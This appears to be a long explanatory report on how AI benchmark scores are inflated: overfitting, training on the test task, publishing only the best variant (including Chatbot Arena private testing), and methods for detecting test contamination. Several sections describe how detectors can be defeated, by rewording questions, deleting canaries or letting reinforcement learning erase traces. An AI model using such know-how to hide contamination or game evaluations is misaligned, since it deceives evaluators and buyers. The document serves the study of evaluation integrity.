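Repeated testing does not necessarily make a popular benchmark useless. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition models. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. According to a summary by Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, largely because the new images differed from the old ones. The models kept nearly the same order. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard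 for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), researchers say they were "deeply surprised" by how little harm years of reuse had done.

The Kaggle study mentioned earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, which is used to score contestants during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. A team that has overfitted to the public part should score lower on the private part. Even among the top 10% of submissions, the gap in accuracy was typically less than one point. The clearest exceptions had unusual tests, including one with only 90 public examples and another whose data came from seven people.

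Blum and Hardt suggest a reason. If contestants pay attention only when a new model clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

An experiment by Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test changes rankings much more when only one design gets the advantage. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight designs on each of five benchmarks, and chose the training settings using either separate validation data or the test itself. Tuning on the test raised the average score in all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, by between 0.1 and 2.8 points. Only 2 of the 40 changed rank when every design was tuned this way, but 18 overtook a rival when just one design was tuned on the test at a time.

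AI vendors are probably closer to the second situation, since they don't have to tune equally hard. Fregonara and colleagues also chose settings at random, and they acknowledge that using earlier scores to guide the search could inflate results more.

Two other differences give reason to doubt that the older evidence carries over. Kaggle contestants gain nothing by overfitting to the public score, because the private score decides the prize, whereas a vendor gets its publicity from the public score. Many current tests are also short, and the attack gains more on a short test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, while the largest public test set in the Kaggle study's four main examples had about 530,000 items, enough that the attack would gain less than a point with 101 coin-toss sheets.

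The most important difference between the studies is that the Kaggle comparison can reveal overfitting to particular questions but not training on the test task. The two parts of a Kaggle test have the same topics, format and style, so a model tuned to that style would do equally well on both. Kaggle contestants also start from the same training set, whereas AI vendors choose their own data. The low rate of overfitting on Kaggle is therefore compatible with the large changes in ranking that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

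### Is practising for a type of task gaming?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is not malpractice. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. They argue that vendors under competitive pressure will prepare for known tests anyway and that nobody can reliably detect or prevent this, so evaluators should give every model the same preparation. Practice can also be useful in itself, since a model that has repaired thousands of synthetic bugs may be better at repairing real ones.

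Branford and Kraft take the opposite view and count close tailoring to SWE-bench as a less obvious form of gaming. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, want AI tests to work more like university entrance exams, with secret questions, supervision and regular renewal. They complain that AI developers can train on test sets, submit without limit and report selectively, "often within current norms". Secret questions would stop a vendor from training on the answers, but the vendor could still practise the format, as students do for entrance exams.

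The Olympic comparison is imperfect because the runners wanted to win that particular race, while a benchmark matters to a buyer only as a sign of how well the system will do other work. Whether practice counts as gaming therefore depends on what it improves. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, so getting better at choosing among four options is gaming, even if nobody at the company saw it that way. Practice at repairing Python bugs isn't gaming if the model also gets better at repairing bugs in projects outside the test, but the vendor would still mislead buyers if it presented the resulting score as evidence of general programming skill.

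## How much does publishing only the best result inflate a score?

A vendor that privately tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score can inflate its result through luck, even if it never trains on the test or learns from the test's feedback. In the coin-toss example, submitting the best of 101 random answer sheets raised the expected score from 50% to about 54%. The vendor's gain depends on how many versions it tests and how correlated their scores are.

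### The best of several equal variants

Suppose a vendor has k variants of a coding agent, each with a true success rate of 90%, and runs them all on the same 500 tasks. Each score has a standard error, σ, of 1.34 points. Part of that error is common to all the variants, because an easy set of 500 tasks would help every one of them. If ρ is the correlation between two variants' scores, the score of variant v is

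score of v = true rate + σ√ρ · Z + σ√(1 − ρ) · e_v

Here Z is the luck that all variants share, and e_v is the luck of variant v alone. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

Z moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which variant wins, and it averages zero. By picking the highest score, the vendor picks the largest e_v. The published score therefore exceeds the true rate, on average, by

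σ × √(1 − ρ) × m_k

where m_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws.

| Variants tested (k) | m_k | Gain if ρ = 0 (points) | Gain if ρ = 0.56 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of variants. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than a point, so luck of this kind cannot explain a gap of 15 or 20 points on a test of this size. But it can easily produce a narrow lead over a rival, and the effect is larger on short tests. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 3 points, and the best of 27 independent variants would gain nearly 6 points.

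In practice the variants will differ in ability, so some of the gain is real. Suppose their true rates have a standard deviation of τ and their errors are independent. The winner's score will then exceed the variants' average by m_k × √(τ² + σ²). A share of that excess, τ²/(τ² + σ²), comes from higher ability, and the rest is luck. If τ equals σ, half of the winner's apparent advantage will disappear in a new test.

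### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private testing comes from Chatbot Arena. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues used an automated script to collect 5,864 of its match-ups between anonymous models and ask the models who they were. They attributed ten unreleased models to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

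The count of 27 is an estimate. For seven of the models it rests on 18 answers in total, in which the model called itself Llama. Another company's model could give the same answer if the company had built it on Meta's open weights. On the other hand, the researchers could not identify 14 other private models, some of which may have been Meta's. They also never saw the private scores, so they could not check whether Meta published its best one. (The version of Llama 4 that Meta put on the leaderboard also differed from the one it released, which is a separate problem.)

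The paper uses a simulation and a live experiment to estimate how much private testing can raise a model's score. The Arena computes scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which infers each AI model's strength from its wins and losses. On this scale, a model should beat one rated 100 points lower about 64% of the time, and one rated 11 points lower about 52% of the time.

The simulation drew the true scores of a vendor's variants from a normal distribution and recorded the best. The main text reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while an appendix gives 50 points from 20. These figures depend almost entirely on how much the variants were assumed to differ. The best of ten draws is expected to fall 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions of the same model.

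Luck alone would produce far less. By the appendix's formula, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Each variant gets its own votes, so the errors are nearly independent. The best of 10 identical variants would therefore score about 10 points too high, and the best of 27 about 13. For 50 identical variants, the appendix gives 18 points instead of the exact figure of 14, because it uses an approximation that is too high for so few variants.

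In the live experiment, the team entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

Cohere competes on the Arena, and the study grew out of its complaint that the Arena was showing one of Cohere's models to users too rarely. The paper discloses this background, which doesn't affect the arithmetic but is a reason to read the paper's stronger language about other companies with care.

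### The Arena's reply

LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 calculated above. It also noted that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, roughly ±27 and ±20 points. The 17-point gap between their scores is about one standard error, which chance would typically produce, so it is no evidence of a difference in quality. However, a vendor free to choose between the copies could still publish 1,069.

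The Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation doesn't distinguish a lucky score from a better model, and argues that helping vendors find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job". The statistical objection is correct. One case in the paper's appendix assumes that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With an error of 6.3 points, only about 9% of the winner's advantage would be luck.

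But "better" here means better at winning Arena votes. If a variant wins because voters like its tone, choosing it raises the score without helping a buyer who wants accurate answers, and collecting more votes would not reduce this kind of inflation.

The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was secret. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the Arena, published a policy in March 2024 that covered unreleased models. But LMArena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that every vendor may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. LMArena denied favouring large companies and said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before then and began doing so to study the practice.

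LMArena also defended itself by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a vendor releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied that a vendor can still test dozens of models, release the one that scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished. The unpublished scores would also have helped outsiders judge how good the vendor is at building models.

LMArena has since revised its policy to label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the vendor had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar label to any model that has been tested anonymously, and still allows vendors to test several variants. Arena (2026) also requires vendors to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release.

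Fresh votes remove the luck, since the vendor couldn't select on them. But if the Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 earlier ones instead of replacing them, 60% of the inflation remains. The label also doesn't help on launch day, when a vendor's announcement gets most of its attention. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would require the Arena to publish every private score and limit each vendor to a few variants, for example three at a time. After 3,000 votes, the best of three identical variants would gain about 5 points, compared with 13 for the best of 27.

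### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

Outsiders can rarely correct a score for hidden selection, because they don't know how many variants the vendor tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, suggest calculating how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the published lead over a particular rival by its standard error. Call the result z.
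2. Take as the null hypothesis that none of the vendor's variants is truly better than the rival. The case in which luck is most likely to produce a large lead is the one where all of them are exactly as good as the rival, so use that case.
3. For a given k, calculate the probability that the best of k variants would lead by at least z through luck.
4. Find the largest k for which this probability is no more than 0.05.

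If the variants' leads were independent, the probability in step 3 would be 1 − Φ(z)^k, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. Leads usually move together, partly because the vendor subtracts the same rival's score from each. The general formula is

p = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √r · H)/√(1 − r))^k]

where H is a standard normal draw for the luck that the leads share, and r is the correlation between them. It equals 1 − (1 − ρ)/(2(1 − ρ_b)), with ρ_b standing for the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's.

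Yang and Chen applied this to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired public ranking that averaged six benchmarks. The top model's lead over its nearest rival from another developer was 2.61 standard errors. If the vendor tested only one model, a lead that large has a probability of about 0.005 under the null hypothesis. With 27 independent leads, the probability rises to 0.12. The lead would survive 11 independent tries. It would survive more if the hidden variants resembled one another:

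| Assumed minimum correlation between variants | Variants the lead survives | Same, allowing for error in the estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

Yang and Chen call a plot of the number of variants against the assumed correlation a sensitivity curve. The right-hand column allows for error in the estimates of the standard error and the correlation with the rival, both of which selection may have distorted. With that allowance, the top model's lead would survive 27 variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.85.

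Nobody outside the company can measure this correlation, and even for public models the result depends on the method. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. The variants' results had a correlation of about 0.90 across all individual questions, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The variants agreed much less on GSM8K, which has about a tenth as many questions as MMLU and therefore contributed 91% of the random error in the average. Using 0.90 instead of 0.46 in the best-of-k formula would cut the estimated gain by more than half.

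The result also depends on which parts of the benchmark are treated as random. When the researchers imagined drawing new MMLU subjects as well as new questions, the correlation between average scores rose to 0.92. An auditor therefore has to decide what the leaderboard is supposed to represent before choosing a correlation.

### An audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen then checked 394 claims from the same leaderboard. Each claim was that one model was better than the next-ranked model from a different developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the vendor had tested only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, compared with the 1.645 required for significance in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

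This result is more evidence of crowded leaderboards than of hidden selection. Neighbours in a list of 395 models will usually have close scores, and a model may still be clearly better than one 50 places below it. The audit shows that the 391 claims cannot be settled with the leaderboard's questions, not that they are false.

When Yang and Chen corrected for 27 hidden variants with a minimum correlation of 0.56, two of the other three claims, including the top model's, were no longer supported. The method did not apply to the third claim because the two models were too similar, but a simpler and more cautious correction still supported the lead. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model's lead of 3.01 standard errors remained supported under every correction they tried at those settings.

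On the Arena, scores of models from the same company had correlations close to zero. Picking the best of several scores inflates the result most when the scores are independent, so this is the least favourable case for a vendor. The experimental Llama 4 model led the model ranked just below it by only one standard error, which would not be statistically significant even if there had been no hidden variants.

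The sensitivity curve doesn't estimate how many variants a vendor tested, or show that the vendor tested more than one. Yang and Chen take the figure of 27 variants from Meta's testing on the Arena, and they have no private records from the developers in their audit. The method assumes that the vendor chose all its candidates before seeing any scores. If a team builds each new variant in response to the last result, as in the overfitting attacks described earlier, the calculation offers no guarantee.

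### Choosing settings, attempts and benchmarks

A vendor can get 27 scores to choose from with only three model variants, by testing each with every combination of three prompts and three harnesses. Epoch AI's scores for gpt-oss varied no more between setups than between repeated runs of one setup, so a developer that published the highest of them would probably be publishing a lucky run.

Evaluators can reduce this luck by averaging scores over several settings. Yang and Chen cite Solomon Messing's estimate that choosing among 27 variants could gain 56 Arena points if the testing procedure ignores variation from the judge, prompt and temperature. A better-designed procedure would reduce the estimated gain to 32 points.

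Repeated attempts can inflate a score in two ways. For example, an agent might always solve 425 of 500 tasks, never solve 25, and solve each of the remaining 50 half the time. Its true success rate is 90%, and the standard deviation from run to run is √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.5 tasks, or 0.7 points. If the vendor runs the whole test ten times and publishes the best run, the expected score is about 91.1%. If the vendor instead counts a task as solved when any of the ten attempts succeeds, the score is about 95%. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell which method produced it.

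A vendor can make its model appear better than an equally good rival by choosing which benchmarks to publish. Suppose the two models are equally good on 20 benchmarks, and the measured lead on each has an independent standard error of 2 points. If the vendor publishes only the five benchmarks where its lead is largest, it will show an average lead of about 2.4 points. There is also a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 leads will be statistically significant in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

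Longer tests would reduce that luck, but they wouldn't stop a vendor from leaving out subjects in which its model is actually weaker. Such omissions could explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro looked weaker on CAISI's benchmarks than on those its developer chose. Picking the best benchmarks doesn't improve the product customers get, though picking the best model variant may.

An outsider can look for dropped benchmarks by comparing a vendor's new table of results with its previous ones. If a benchmark disappears just as a rival takes the lead on it, it is worth asking why, and an independent test can often supply the missing score. The omission alone proves little, since vendors also drop tests that have become too easy or that turned out to contain errors.

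## Can a test show that a model was trained on the questions?

Unlike publishing only the best result, contamination may leave a trace in the model, because training on a benchmark's questions changes how the model responds to them. Outsiders can look for that change in several ways, but the more rigorous methods need access that vendors seldom give. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that no single method covers every type of contamination.

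### Does the model prefer the published order?

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses these probabilities to test whether a model was trained on a benchmark file. If the order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should give the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one, while a model that has memorised the file may give the published order a higher probability.

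The simplest version of the test compares the published order with m random shuffles:

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

Here b is the number of shuffles to which the model assigns a higher probability than to the published order. If there are 99 shuffles and the published order has the highest probability, b is 0 and p is 1/100, or 0.01.

This version can never give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take an enormous number of shuffles. It also requires the published order to beat nearly all of them. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a version that splits the file into shards:

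1. Divide the file into blocks of consecutive questions, for example 50 blocks of 20.
2. For each block, take the logarithm of the published order's probability and subtract the average for shuffled versions of the same block.
3. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

If the average difference is 1 and the standard deviation across 50 blocks is 2, the standard error is 2/√50 ≈ 0.28. The average is about 3.5 standard errors above zero, and p is about 0.0005. The published order only has to be somewhat more likely than average in most blocks for the test to give a small p-value.

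The researchers checked the test by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, some included once and others up to 100 times. The sharded test detected all seven sets included ten or more times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, but missed all three included once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. In a further experiment, the limit of reliable detection was around four copies.

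On five public models, the test found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a science benchmark called ARC-Easy. The researchers ran 35 tests, not counting MMLU, which needed special treatment. A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below 0.05/35 ≈ 0.0014, so even this result is borderline.

A vendor could train on the questions and still easily pass the order test by rewording or shuffling them first. The test can also flag a model that wasn't trained on the questions if their published order isn't arbitrary, for example because the file groups similar questions together. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's subject files have this problem, and they ask benchmark authors to shuffle questions before publishing them.

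The test also needs token probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering the Tells* that major vendors increasingly restrict or disable access to them.

### Telling seen text from unseen text

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. One method, Loss, measures how well the model predicts the text. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities, on the theory that a memorised text contains few very unlikely tokens.

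Researchers usually grade these methods by AUROC (also called AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect method gives 100%.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods on models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the training data was known. In most settings the methods did barely better than guessing. The models had been trained on a huge amount of text with only a few passes over it, and many texts outside the training data closely resembled texts in it. In earlier studies that reported success, the texts from inside and outside the training data often came from different periods, so a method could do well just by telling old text from new.

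Stronger methods compare the suspect model with reference models that the tester trains. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to models of up to a billion parameters, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. An outsider who doesn't know what a commercial model was trained on could not build good reference models for it.

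Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference still works if the tester pools many documents. Suppose training on a question raises its membership score by 0.2 standard deviations. For a single question, the AUROC would be only 56%. But the average over 500 seen questions would exceed the average over 500 comparable unseen ones by about 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the model was trained on the first set.

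Comparable unseen questions are hard to find. If the unseen set happens to be less predictable by the same 0.2 standard deviations, pooling will produce equally strong evidence against a model that was not trained on the test questions.

Lau and colleagues developed a pooled method that doesn't need probabilities. They ask a model to predict a token in a document twice, once with extracts from three similar documents and once without. The extracts tend to improve predictions of unfamiliar text but worsen predictions of memorised text. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. For one patent document that a model had seen, 11 of 13 changed predictions got worse, a score of 0.85. For an unseen patent document, 1 of 11 did, a score of 0.09.

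Across 11 open models, this method separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUROC of 95%. All the unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data, so Duan and colleagues' objection applies here too. Lau and colleagues reply that a difference in dates would hardly explain why helpful context makes predictions worse.

The method worked much less well on five commercial models. Two Claude models usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, so their results were unreliable. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, suspect datasets scored close to datasets from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the newer datasets on any of the five models. They may still have been trained on it, because the method has few changes to count when a model already predicts a familiar test almost perfectly. Lau and colleagues conclude that such outside evidence cannot prove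 by itself that a vendor trained on particular data.

### Markers planted in advance

Benchmark creators can make detection easier by adding a marker to the test before they publish it. The simplest is a canary string, a unique random code in the benchmark's files. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on a document containing the code. But that document may not have included the questions, and a developer who wanted to train on them could delete the code first.

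Test items with arbitrary answers give more precise evidence. Suppose a benchmark's developers add 20 four-option questions that have no right answer and choose the "correct" option for each at random. A model that hasn't seen the answer key will match about five. The chance of matching 12 or more is about 0.0009, however the model tends to choose among options, because the answers were drawn independently of the model. The developers would leave these items out of the published score.

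*DyePack* (2025) uses a more elaborate version of this idea, with several planted patterns that each have a randomly generated target. It uses several targets because an innocent model might happen to favour any single one. *DyePack* can calculate the rate of false accusations before testing any model.

Another option is to mark the wording of the questions. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) has a language model rephrase each question so that it contains more tokens from a secret "green" list. A model trained on the rephrased questions should predict green tokens more often than chance. If half would be green by chance and 52% of 10,000 independent predictions are green, the excess is four standard errors (p is about 0.00003). A developer who rephrased the questions again would weaken the watermark.

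None of these markers can help with a benchmark that is already public without them.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

An outsider with only chat access to a model can still ask it to reproduce the test. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python repair tasks that it introduced in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned the benchmark.

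OpenAI first audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation and rejected other working repairs. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned.
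- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI had picked tasks that its model often failed. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 from their descriptions, an agent without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%. This is only a rough ceiling, because an agent might guess some of the missing details. Still, a vendor claiming 90% would need to explain how its agent passed some of those 82 tasks.

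The flawed tasks also happened to provide possible evidence that a model had trained on the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. That detail would have helped it pass, but it could have come from Django's public release notes rather than the benchmark.

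OpenAI then checked for memorised material more systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, tests and original human repair, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to adjust its approach and try different prompts. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the questioned model had revealed. For the strongest cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

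All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini produced the exact repair and details of the description when given only a task's identifier. Claude quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair when given a short extract of the description, but this is weaker evidence because a good programmer could have guessed much of the repair from that extract.

The published examples are convincing evidence that the models were exposed to those tasks. But OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. It also did not report trying the same questions on tasks created after the models were trained, which would have shown how often a good guess looks like memorization.

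On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It argued that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probing had found fewer and milder cases of exposure. It also advised benchmark authors to take precautions such as password protection.

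OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months after making it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated in July that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so others cannot rescore models on the sound ones. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both continued to report coding scores while acknowledging signs of memorisation in the footnotes.

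### Reinforcement learning can hide the evidence

Training on test questions has become harder to detect with reasoning models, which write out long step-by-step solutions before answering. Developers often train these models first to imitate worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated the first stage of training. They trained a model on worked solutions to half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks and kept the other half unseen. They ran ten detectors before and after reinforcement learning on clean data. In a separate experiment, they trained four finished reasoning models on the test questions as a last step.

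Five of the ten detectors were near chance from the start, with AUROCs between 50% and 56% on the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other five did better at first:

| Detector | AUROC after contaminated first stage (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After contamination as the last step, average of four models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1 | 80.1 | 60.4 |
| Loss | 75.5 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
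| Min-K% | 75.0 | 61.3 | 58.1 |
| Max-K% | 69.8 | 52.4 | 54.9 |
| Ref | 65.5 | 58.1 | 51.2 |

LiRA, which uses a reference model, still worked fairly well after this short period of reinforcement learning, but it assumes that the tester knows what kind of data the developer used. Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% fell to near chance after longer training (156 steps).

The contaminated model kept much of its advantage. Before reinforcement learning, it scored an average of 8.8 points higher than a model trained only on clean data. After both models had the same clean reinforcement learning, it still led by 5.0 points. More imitation training on clean data did not hide the contamination, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the effect.

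Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the model. Their analysis suggests that clipping makes the model's confidence on unseen questions catch up with its confidence on seen ones, which removes the difference the detectors measure. When they switched clipping off, the Loss detector's AUROC fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

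Contamination in the last step raised one model's average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, and another's from 54.4% to 57.1%. Most detectors did little better than guessing. (The paper's text gives an average of 58.7% for LiRA, but that average leaves out the fourth and largest model.) The models' confidence rose by about the same amount on the unseen half as on the seen half. They may have learned to solve that type of problem instead of memorising particular solutions, much like the models trained on the test task. A detector that compares seen and unseen questions of the same type will miss this.

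A developer could also put test questions into the reinforcement learning itself. This stage rewards correct answers without training the model to reproduce a particular text, so there may be no unusually predictable text to find. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, propose a method called Self-Critique for this case:

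1. Ask the model to solve the problem, and record its entropy at each token. Entropy is a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next.
2. Show the model its solution, ask for a different one, and record the entropy again.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences, and multiply it by the length of the shorter response divided by the length of the longer.

Two responses of 400 and 500 tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would score 0.9 × (400/500) = 0.72. A high score suggests that the model is stuck on a solution that earned rewards in training.

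On four sets of mathematics and logic problems, Self-Critique had an average AUROC of 70% for one model and 64% for another, compared with 59% and 54% for the best existing detector. Even 70% is too low to justify accusing anyone based on a single question. If the scores of seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen questions would identify only about 18% of the seen ones.

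Two of the four problem sets came from the AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. With 15 seen and 15 unseen questions, the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 11 points, so the result on either set alone is very uncertain. Self-Critique also worked less well when the questions had probably appeared in the model's earlier training, as may be true of any older public benchmark. It still needs some token probabilities, though the top three at each step are nearly enough.

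### Did exposure raise the score?

Even proof that a model saw the questions doesn't show how much that raised its score. Ganhotra cites research in which models did 32–62.5% worse on the coding problems least similar to their training data than on the most similar ones. Memorisation could explain the gap, but so could the fact that common kinds of problem are often easier.

To isolate the effect, Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, created 2,048 programming tasks with four options each. The right option depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Exposure to the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and programming language. The gain hardly changed when Singh reworded the tasks, and some of it remained after deeper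 changes to their structure.

Yet each version's accuracy on those tasks rose only from about 25%, the rate for guessing, to between 28% and 36%, even after it had trained 64 times on every fact in its half. The size of the gain depends on the training settings, so these figures can't be used to correct a commercial model's score.

The effect of contamination also depends on how many copies of the test a model was trained on. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of models trained from scratch with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, and improved sharply at around 100 copies. The order test could detect about four copies in Oren and colleagues' experiments, so it may detect contamination that barely affects a score. A test may also miss contamination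 that still raises scores. In Wang and colleagues' short experiments, the model kept a five-point advantage while the evidence of contamination faded, although adding test questions only to the reinforcement learning stage made no significant difference to scores.

Only the vendor of a commercial model could directly measure how much training on the questions changed its score, because that would require a second version trained in the same way but without the questions. Outsiders usually have to compare the model's score on the old questions with its score on new ones of the same kind and difficulty.

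## Does the score survive new questions?

In a matched fresh test, an outsider writes new questions with the same topics, format and difficulty as the old ones, then runs the system on both sets with the same settings. The outsider doesn't need to see the training data. A lower score on the new set could mean that the new questions are harder, so the outsider also tests reference systems that probably never trained on the old questions.

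### The excess drop

The excess drop is the suspect's fall from old to new questions, minus the average fall of the reference systems. Suppose each set has 1,000 questions. The suspect falls from 88% to 80%, and a reference system falls from 85% to 82%. The excess drop is 8 − 3 = 5 points. If the four scores are independent, its standard error is

SE = √((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.82 × 0.18)/1,000) ≈ 0.023

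or about 2.3 points. The excess drop is 2.15 standard errors, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.03. With only 100 questions in each set, the standard error would be 7.4 points and the same drop would mean nothing.

Treating the scores as independent usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them, because both systems answer the same questions and tend to fail the same ones. If their results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points and p is about 0.002.

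The choice of reference systems matters more than this refinement. Good candidates include models trained before the old test came out and open models whose training data anyone can search. If a reference system also trained on the old questions, the excess drop will be too small.

A reference system should also start with a score close to the suspect's. Suppose the new questions cut every system's odds of a right answer by 40%. A reference system that scored 98% would lose 1.3 points, but a suspect that scored 85% would lose 7.7. The suspect would lose over 6 points more than the reference system even if no one had gamed the benchmark.

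### GSM1k and what it found

The best-known matched test of language models is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitate the school mathematics test GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Scale AI built it. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones, aiming for a set number of solution steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem whose answers didn't match. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

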